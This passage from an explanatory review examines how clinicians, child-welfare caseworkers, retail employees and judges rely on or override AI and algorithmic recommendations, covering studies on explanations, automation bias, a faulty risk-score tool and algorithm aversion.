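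Some of the difference may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and those at the top of its lists may have been unusually believable. The study also counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 whenever her answer matched the model's, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the three formats helped radiologists do better than the model by itself.

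### Unsafe doses beside a simulated patient

In both of these studies, the wrong output was a believable diagnosis. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied what happens when the advice is extreme. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated hospital room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a screen showing AI recommendations and a researcher playing the nurse.

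Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and went through the same steps for each.

1. The physician examined the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.
2. The screen showed the AI's recommended doses, with explanations.
3. The physician prescribed again and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
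4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, and told physicians that the system had done well on past records but had never had a trial on new patients. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. Two of the other five were unsafe, with extreme overdosing or underdosing. One was to dramatically increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

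Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. If a real system made 1,000 recommendations and 950 were safe, physicians stopping at these rates would block about 42 of the 50 unsafe doses and 276 of the safe ones. The benefit might still outweigh the harm, because an extreme dose can kill, while a physician who stops a safe dose can give her own. Her dose may be just as good, since nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis.

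The explanations don't seem to have contributed much. The screen showed how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important features and the three most influential past cases. The 19 physicians with usable data from eye-tracking glasses fixated on the AI screen 37 percent more often after unsafe recommendations than after safe ones. But they didn't look more at the explanations, and they didn't go back to the chart or the monitor either.

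The physicians had probably recognised the danger from the dose itself, which they could compare with the one they had just prescribed. Festor and colleagues reasonably question whether explanations can protect patients from unsafe advice. But their study can't measure the effect, because every physician had the explanations. A physician may also have understood an explanation at a glance.

Physicians were sometimes influenced even by recommended doses they stopped. After an unsafe recommendation, physicians changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. They gave both kinds of advice about the same weight, but unsafe doses were usually further from their first prescription, so the same weight could produce a larger change.

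### When explanations helped, and when they did harm

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six (including Jabbour's study) and worsened performance in two.

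Results vary partly because an explanation can make clinicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. In two of the studies in the review, explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's correct advice, and performance improved. In three, they made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. The same persuasive display could have either effect, depending on how often the model was right during the experiment. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for appropriate trust instead of more trust.

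These counts give a small study as much weight as a large one, and a study that found "no difference" may have been too small to detect one. The review also defined explanations broadly, so its five successes and two failures may involve quite different displays. Explanations of a particular patient's result improved performance or agreement more than general accounts of how the model worked, but two studies that compared different ways of explaining individual results found no difference in performance.

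A second review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that separates the effect of a model's prediction from that of its heat map. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and then to 88.5 percent with the heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons had the most practice by then. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, as it did in Jabbour's results with the standard model.

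The timing of advice may also matter. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. This conflicts with the practice of having people decide first, which reduced overreliance in experiments with general participants but also seemed to make them reluctant to change their answers.

### Lower trust without rejection

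Some studies in the review found that explaining a wrong recommendation lowered clinicians' trust in it, but an experiment with nurses suggests that lower trust may not be enough to change their decisions. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted by GPT-4. Ten recommendations were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong.

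Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one. The trust score was the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it.

Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, but participants still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16.5 percent of the correct ones, or 13.2 percent excluding 50 decisions that the survey failed to record and the researchers counted as rejections.

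The drop in trust changed few decisions, perhaps because it was small. For a nurse with no more than ten years' experience and an easier case, the study's statistical model estimates average trust at about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0 for a wrong one. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, she might trust the wrong recommendation less without distrusting it. However, Choudhury and colleagues caution that these averages don't show whether any particular participant noticed an error and accepted the recommendation anyway.

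Participants still made the right decision 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted every recommendation and 52 percent if they had rejected every one. But with a model that was right in 80 percent of cases, the same rates of acceptance and rejection would produce 77 percent right decisions, which is worse than accepting every recommendation. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right did not prevent these problems, although 21 cases gave them little time to learn.

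The study was a small pilot that did not compare different explanations, and the researchers did not verify that participants were licensed professionals.

### Correct advice that examiners ignored

Focusing on wrong advice can hide how many patients would benefit if doctors followed the model more often. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found far more underreliance than overreliance. They showed 22 endoscopists, who examine the digestive tract with a camera, 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists had to judge whether each video showed cancer or an early stage of it. An AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay.

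The table counts 1,034 diagnoses that examiners made both without and with the AI.

| Examiner's diagnosis, without AI → with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong → right | 86 | 5 |
| Right → wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong → wrong | 154 | 79 |

By these counts, examiners were right 69 percent of the time without the AI and 74 percent with it, while the AI alone was right 85 percent of the time. The examiners' final diagnosis was wrong despite correct advice 165 times, the 16 percent of cases that Roser and colleagues report. They gave up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice only 20 times.

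In 240 cases, the examiner started out wrong and the AI was right. Examiners corrected themselves in 86 of these, or 36 percent. This is close to the 34 percent that Berger, Analytis and colleagues found across ten datasets, so training in endoscopy didn't make these examiners much more willing to take good advice.

In interviews with Roser and colleagues, examiners often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The researchers think that explanations and confidence scores might help, but they tested neither. An explanation would have to convince a doctor that the model had detected something she had missed, which is the opposite of what Jabbour's team wanted from its heat maps.

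The overlay sometimes flickered, which gave examiners an unplanned hint about the AI's reliability. It had stayed on screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82 percent of the cases where examiners changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5 percent of those where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. A flickering overlay may be a useful warning sign, but these figures cover only diagnoses that examiners changed, so they don't show how often the overlay also flickers over a real tumour.

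Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It rose when the AI was switched on and fell when the AI was removed, but accuracy did not fall with the removal.

### Experts and less experienced clinicians

Experts can usually check a model's answer against more knowledge of their own, which should help them reject bad advice. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, two studies found that experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. Five of ten studies also found that experts agreed with the AI less often overall, while the other five found no clear relationship. Rejecting more advice overall, both good and bad, helps only people who are at least as good as the model.

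AI improved performance more for non-experts than for experts in six studies, more for experts in two, and about equally for both groups in nine. Non-experts may have benefited more often because they usually have more to gain from the same model.

The Barrett's examiners only partly fit this pattern. With the AI, non-experts improved from 68 to 75 percent and experts from 71 to 74 percent. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, non-experts corrected it 38 percent of the time and experts 28 percent. But the AI alone was much more accurate than the experts, so they would have gained by following it more often. The study had only four experts, and its finding that they were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported is based on 11 decisions.

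In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, wanted a second opinion 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for seniors. Juniors stopped only slightly fewer unsafe doses outright, and both groups either stopped or sought help with more than 90 percent of them. After each physician had decided about one of the unsafe doses, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change their mind. Two juniors who had stopped the dose then let it through, but no seniors did. A hospital could reasonably let juniors use such a system only when a senior colleague is within reach.

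It isn't clear whether experts make better use of explanations than non-experts. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. In another, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to help both more and less experienced radiologists. The nurses and physicians with more than ten years' experience lowered their trust more sharply when a recommendation was wrong, but Choudhury and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later studies.

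### From written cases to a hospital ward

Short written cases let researchers run experiments that would be impossible or unethical on a ward. The researchers know the right diagnosis, can give hundreds of clinicians the same patient, and can supply a model they know is biased without hurting anyone. Random assignment then shows whether the display caused a difference. Jabbour's study is therefore strong evidence that many clinicians can overlook a fault that the researchers thought was obvious.

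These studies are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a hospital. As in the experiments with general participants, mistakes were unusually common in all of them. For example, a third of the simulated doses were unsafe, and just over half of the nurses' recommendations were wrong. A ward doctor might also know the model's weaknesses from using it for a long time. Only one of the 45 studies in the review followed decisions over time.

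Whoever writes a case also decides which facts the clinician gets. On a ward, a doctor who finds a prediction odd can listen to the patient's chest again, order another test or wait an hour to see what happens. The survey offered none of these ways to catch an error. A doctor on a ward can also accept part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often did this or put off acting on the advice. A choice between "accept" and "reject" can't capture either response.

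In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors expect time pressure to compound errors from automation bias. But in one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, a time limit made unaided clinicians less accurate, while those with an AI relied on it and did as well as colleagues who had no limit. The same reliance would be dangerous if the AI were wrong, and a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to study a heat map.

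The simulation resembled a ward more closely than the written cases did, because physicians could examine the mannequin and had to deal with an insistent colleague. But they saw one patient at a time, made one decision about each and had no time pressure. In the review, 43 of the 45 studies took place outside real clinical settings.

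## Deployed systems and field experiments

Because of a software fault, child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw wrong risk scores for real children, which no researcher could ethically have arranged. Workers on the county's hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each one, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

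### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

The tool described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used two models to estimate, for every child in the case, the chance of another call to the hotline and the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home. It converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest. A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory" flag, which meant the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

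The fault was in the live database queries, which often returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items when the true value was not zero. The model could therefore score a family with six earlier referrals as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the workers did not know about it.

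Researchers reconstructed the correct scores by rerunning the model on corrected inputs, then compared them with the scores shown on screen. Some differences had more ordinary causes than the fault, such as a change in who the county thought had harmed the child. Nobody managed to reproduce the fault, so the researchers could not work out what wrong scores families in earlier calls would have received. The "correct" score is also only the one the model should have displayed, and it could still be wrong about the child.

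In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova give counts for 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017. The counts exclude allegations that the law requires to be investigated, because workers had no choice in those cases.

| Displayed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

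Most of the errors were small, and only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. The mandatory flags were affected more, with 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had one showing none on the screen. Another 41 referrals had a flag they should not have had.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of the cases whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. The investigations suggest that the workers chose well, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in that range whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the rest.

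The evidence on wrong flags is weaker. Workers and their supervisors overrode 34 percent of all mandatory flags and 43 percent of the wrong ones, but there were only about 40 wrong flags, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged cases with unflagged ones that had similar correct scores, and found weak evidence that a wrong flag made an investigation more likely. That would be automation bias, but the result did not reach their threshold for statistical significance. The two comparisons are compatible, because a wrong flag could raise the chance of an investigation by less than a correct flag would.

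### What the workers knew, and what they could not see

The workers saw a score and sometimes a flag. The tool was a black box to them because it showed neither the reasons for the score nor the value of any feature. However, they could speak with the caller and check the county's records, which contained the correct information about the family's past. Their corrective overrides are therefore evidence for the value of independent information, but not for the value of transparency.

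Workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. The fault wrongly changed some values to zero, so it mainly affected families with something in their records. A worker who read those records and ignored the score would have screened in the same families, and her decisions would look like corrective overrides. This explanation fits well with the finding that, among cases that should have had a mandatory flag, workers screened in about the same proportion whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

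But the workers can't have ignored the tool altogether. After its introduction, the screen-in rate for cases that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 65 to 77 percent, even though most of those flags never appeared, while the rate for other cases fell from 61 to 49 percent. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the scores displayed for cases with missing flags were usually still fairly high, and suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to families' histories in general.

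A display of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault within days. A worker who had just read about six earlier referrals would probably notice a line reading "earlier referrals: 0". Both papers on the overrides raise this possibility, but also the possibility that workers would have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Nobody tested either possibility in Allegheny County, but online fact-checkers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues opened fewer documents when they could read the AI's reasons.

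An older study of American judges found a partly different pattern. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), as summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, examined Maryland cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too low. The hotline workers held firm against errors in that direction. A calculation that people do by hand is about as readable as a model can be, yet the errors still partly misled the judges. The two jobs differ in too many ways to attribute this to transparency, but the result suggests that people may not check a calculation just because they can.

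### Whether experience made a difference

Many of the Allegheny workers had done the job for years without a score, and perhaps only they knew how to read the records. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who had started later and 49 temporary workers.

Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely. Each additional point in the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points with a junior worker and 0.8 with a senior one, after adjusting for the allegations and other features of the case. Senior workers also screened in more cases at every score, but the data can't establish which group was right.

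When the displayed score was too low, all three groups of workers screened in more cases than when the same score was correct. For cases without a mandatory flag, the difference was 13.8 percentage points for senior workers, 14.8 for junior workers and 14.0 for temporary workers. Workers therefore don't seem to need years of practice without the tool to compensate for scores that are too low, though the junior workers may have learned from colleagues who had that experience.

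Workers were much worse at adjusting for scores that were too high. Across all the groups, they screened in these cases only about 4 percentage points less often than cases with the same score displayed correctly. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, or that inflated scores are harder to recognise. A family could therefore still be investigated partly because of a software error.

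The workers' discretion also kept the racial gap in screening from widening. They screened in 62 percent of referrals involving Black children and 53 percent of the others, the same 9-point gap as before the tool. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that selecting the same number of families by the displayed scores alone would have produced a 15-point gap. They found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than the other, and attributed the smaller gap to the other facts workers considered.

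### Caseworkers who explained the score away

The Allegheny data show decisions but not the conversations behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses video recordings of such conversations in Douglas County, Colorado, made soon after the county introduced a similar tool. In the recordings, small teams of caseworkers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports, and the county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score.

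The tool used 460 items of data to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a less than 5 percent chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance. Teams with access read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before they opened the score, which appeared on a dial next to a chart of the removal rate at each score.

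The teams' response to a score depended mostly on whether it matched their own view. When it did, they said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a matching score. The teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. She could have found out from the chart beside the dial, but the teams discussed only the scores, never the removal rates on the chart.

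When the score differed from their own judgment, the teams usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to alcohol, or lacked information about the current situation. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school, and the team did not send anyone to investigate.

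The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a decision, and both times a team took further action because the score was high (16 and 20). They found no significant relationship between the score and how often teams investigated. In line with those two cases, the county's larger randomised trial, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, found that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

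The teams' objections were partly sound. The model did not use the current report, so only the team would know about a fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. The score also predicted removal over two years, while the team had to decide whether this report justified an investigation now. Even at a score of 20, most children would still be at home two years later. The recordings don't cover what happened to the children, so we can't tell from them how many of the overrides were right.

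Caseworkers also repeatedly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Suppose a team sees a score of 8 for a family whose father was recently convicted of assault. If the caseworkers think the model has already counted the conviction, they have no reason to add it to their own estimate, and they will underestimate the risk. Listing the model's features on the same screen as the score could have prevented this mistake.

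Explaining a tool once is apparently not enough to ensure that people understand it. All the caseworkers had attended a three-hour training session, which explained that the score came from records of child-welfare referrals and public benefits. Yet some said they had not read the training materials, and others did not know which records the tool used. The online experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong instead gave people a list of features as part of the task, and the list reduced errors.

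The teams may have been reluctant to change their decisions partly because the county had them decide before they saw the score. In earlier experiments, deciding first also seemed to make general participants keep their answers. The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, and the county has since updated both the tool and its procedures.

### A readable rule against a black box at a fashion company

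In Douglas County, every team with a score had the same display. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that compared two models, one easier to read than the other. The experiment took place at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store.

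Brown describes the two models in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For example, if a store sold 10, 6 and 5 bags, starting with the most recent week, and the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast would be 5 + 1.8 + 1 = 7.8, and the rule would recommend about eight bags. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and employees could not easily follow its calculation.

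| | Weighted average | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Could employees follow the calculation? | Yes | Not easily |
| Sales history used | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Promotions and holidays | Not used | Used |
| Acceptance of its recommendations | Lower | Higher |
| Running out of stock | More often | Less often |
| Quantity sold and revenue | Lower | Higher |

The researchers had expected employees to accept the readable model's advice more often than the other model's. They report the opposite for decisions that employees regarded as highly uncertain, and say that this held when the two models performed about equally well. If the models were equally good, the employees lost sales by overruling the readable one.

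To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions. Both models sometimes contradicted what an employee had planned to send. When the weighted average did so, employees tried to work out where its number had come from and often invented a story to justify changing it. Such a story may be true, but an employee can come up with one for almost any number. For example, she might decide that four of last week's ten bags were for a wedding party. She replaces the 10 with a 6, which lowers the forecast to 5.8, and sends six bags instead of eight.

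The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means that people reject a readable model's advice because they overestimate their own understanding of how things work. Employees could not see the machine-learning model's reasoning, so they could not pick out parts of it to dispute. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them.

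### What else differed between the two models

The colleagues' involvement is a serious confound. Employees may have accepted the machine-learning model because people they respected had worked on it, in which case a readable model with the same history might have done just as well. Brown reports that the researchers concluded that the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model employees couldn't interrogate mattered. But the experiment didn't include a readable model that colleagues had helped to build or a black box that they hadn't, so it can't separate the two causes.

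A second problem is that the two models used different inputs. An employee who knew that a promotion would start on Friday was right to depart from the weighted average, which did not account for promotions. The machine-learning model did, so the same adjustment would have counted the promotion twice. Some of the difference in acceptance may therefore have been appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance probably does not explain all of the difference, because decisions made with the weighted average turned out worse, but that argument assumes the two models were equally good.

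The researchers conducted the interviews after the surprising result, to explain it. The interviews are good evidence that troubleshooting happened, but much weaker evidence of how much of the gap it caused.

The Douglas County recordings suggest that hiding the calculation may not prevent this kind of reasoning. The caseworkers could not see how their tool combined its 460 items, but they still troubleshot it by guessing about alcohol and family history. A university in New Zealand developed their tool with the county's managers, so colleagues' involvement in development may have been a more important difference than whether users could see the calculation. The comparison is loose, though, because stock allocation and child protection have little in common.

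Tapestry's result also differs from that of the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, although in both settings people made worse decisions when they could see the calculation. In the experiments, people who could see a simple formula stayed closer to it when it was badly wrong, whereas Tapestry's employees departed more often from the formula they could follow. One likely reason is that the employees did this work every day and had a plan before the recommendation arrived, while the online participants knew little about New York apartments. Seeing a calculation may persuade people who have no view of their own, but give those who do something specific to dispute.

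*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), another field experiment, supports part of this account. It examined explanations that list the features behind a prediction. People tend to read such a list as a statement about causes and compare it with their own beliefs. The experiment found that this leads to confirmation bias and disproportionately affects people's confidence in the predictions. For example, an employee might believe that window displays sell handbags, while the explanation lists last year's holiday sales. If the model's number also differs from hers, the explanation gives her an added reason to think the model is mistaken, even if its number is better.

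### Judges who overrode a recommendation

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how often judges correctly override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

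To get around the selective-labels problem, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less by chance. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. Invented figures for defendants with the same risk score show how this helps.

| Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% (strict judge) | 14% |
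| 75% | 17% |
| 90% (lenient judge) | 20% |
| 100% (nobody observed) | 22%, by extending the line |

Misconduct means failing to appear in court or committing another crime. It rises with the release rate because strict judges jail the defendants who seem most dangerous. The extended line gives an estimate of misconduct for the whole group, including the people whom judges jailed. With an estimate for every score, the researchers could calculate how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm chose whom to release. They could then compare that figure with the record of a judge who released the same share of defendants.

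The weakest step is extending the line to a 100 percent release rate. The estimate is fairly safe if the most lenient judges release nearly everyone with a given score, because the line then extends only a little beyond the data. If even those judges jail many such defendants, the estimate depends more on the line's assumed shape.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, so banning overrides would prevent their corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes. The evidence on what set these judges apart is only suggestive, but they seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to highly salient facts. This fits the findings on emergency doctors, who gave too much weight to chest pain.

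The hotline workers seemed to override well and the judges did not, but the workers had an unusually easy task. The score was wrong in more than three-quarters of their cases, and they could look up the facts it had missed. The judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended. The studies also used different standards. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' results with the algorithm's, while the Allegheny researchers mainly asked whether workers treated wrong scores differently from correct ones. Workers could do that and still do worse overall than a correctly functioning model.

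### Which designs varied transparency

Of the four main settings, only Tapestry compared a more readable model with a less readable one.

| Setting | What differed between the cases compared | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Whether the displayed score was correct | Whether people with independent records follow wrong scores |
| Douglas County | Whether a team received a score | How people discuss a score they can't take apart |
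| Tapestry | The model, its inputs, colleagues' involvement and readability | The effect of all four together |
| Bail courts | Which judge heard the case | Whether overrides improve on the algorithm |

A cleaner test would keep the model the same and randomly choose, for each case, whether the screen shows only the score or also the values that went into it. An agency could add this to existing software without withholding the score from anyone. But if seeing the inputs increased from 43 to 53 percent the share of wrong mandatory flags that workers override, detecting that change by the usual statistical standards would require about 390 wrong flags in each group. Allegheny County had 41 in 17 months, so the test would take about 27 years there.

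Scores that were too low were common enough to supply the same number of cases in a little over two months, but only because of the fault, and a county that knew about it would have to repair it at once. To study a model that works properly, researchers would probably have to combine cases from several agencies, or compare the outcomes of all decisions instead of waiting for rare errors.

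## Whether transparency makes people more willing to use a model

The fourth claim for transparency is that it makes people more willing to accept a model when they should. Acceptance matters to anyone who pays for a model, because even a very accurate one doesn't help patients if the staff ignore it.

Researchers measure acceptance in several ways. Stated trust is what people report on a rating scale. People choose whether to use a model in advance, as when a hospital buys the software or a participant in an experiment bets her bonus on its forecasts. They then decide case by case whether to follow the model, and may still override it most of the time.

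None of these measures shows whether people made better decisions by accepting the model's output more often. As with Doctors A and B, that depends on how often the model was right in cases where people used to override it.

### People who have watched a model make mistakes

The best-known experiments on why people reject good models are about the models' mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

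Some participants began by seeing how the model did on 15 students. Others made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results. Some did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than the human forecaster, although in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference could be due to chance.

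In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 on average on a five-point scale, and those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

This research concerns what people do after they see an algorithm err, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that other writers have cited it as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general. Most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it.

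These participants never saw how the model worked, so the studies don't test transparency. But they suggest that a display that makes a model's flaws easier to see could discourage people from using it, even when it still performs better than they do.

### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its predictions slightly. Participants predicted school pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test. Everyone learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then chose between using it and relying only on their own predictions. The table shows how many chose the model.

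| Permitted change to each prediction | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

A change of 2 percentiles can correct little of a 17.5-percentile error, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it. The preference also applied to human predictions. When the predictions came from another participant, being allowed to adjust them raised the share of people who used them from 21 to 41 percent.

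Participants who could adjust the model's predictions also made smaller errors overall, because more of them used the model. Suppose the model's predictions are off by 18 percentiles on average, people's own predictions by 24, and model predictions that people have adjusted by 19. If 32 percent of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on their own predictions, the average error is 22.1. If 76 percent adjust the model's predictions and the rest rely on their own, the average error falls to 20.2, even though the adjustments make the model's predictions worse.

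In a third study, 818 people online had to use the model for ten predictions and then learned how large the errors had been. In the next round, 30 percent of those who had been free to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been. Being able to adjust the model therefore seems to have improved people's opinion of the model itself.

Limiting adjustments also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, and people who could change it freely were off by 20.3. But Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight limit may not help when people have important information that the model lacks. If the emergency doctor's software let her raise a 2 percent risk to no more than 4 percent, she could not properly correct it for a patient with asthma.

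### Transparency and adjustment in the same experiment

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the adjustment experiment with a readable model. They asked 280 people online to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, from six features such as temperature and time of day. The model was a sum of curves, like the pneumonia model, and participants knew it was off by 80 bikes on average. About half saw the curves.

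Separately, the researchers varied whether participants could change the model's predictions. Participants who could change the predictions freely always saw them and didn't have to choose between the model's predictions and their own.

| Condition | Chose the model | Average error in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 51% | 128 |
| Changes of up to 50 bikes | 74% | 110 |
| Free changes | No choice | 100 |
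| Curves hidden | 60% | 116 |
| Curves shown | 64% | 109 |

Letting people make limited changes raised use of the model by 23 percentage points. Showing them the curves raised it by about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues found no sign that transparency replaced control or made it more effective, as they had thought it might.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of transparency. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in use runs from 11 points lower to 18 points higher. The effect on error is also uncertain. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on error of the size they observed.

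Participants also saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose. The study therefore tests whether a general explanation of a model persuades people to adopt it, and provides little evidence about the effect of showing reasons next to each prediction. The curves may also have taught people something about bike rentals, which could make their own guesses more accurate without making them more willing to accept the model's.

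### Reasons compared with results

If people care mainly about whether a model works, its results may persuade them more than an explanation of how it works. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants first estimated on their own the chance that two people who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then estimated it again with a machine-learning model's prediction.

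Some participants saw which features affected the model's predictions in general, some saw which ones affected its prediction for that particular couple, and others saw no explanation. Some people in each group also learned the real outcome after each case. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction.

Learning the outcomes reliably moved people closer to the model, but neither kind of reason did. The table shows how much participants' errors shrank once they had the model's predictions.

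| Reasons shown | Without outcomes | With outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| General | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| For the particular couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

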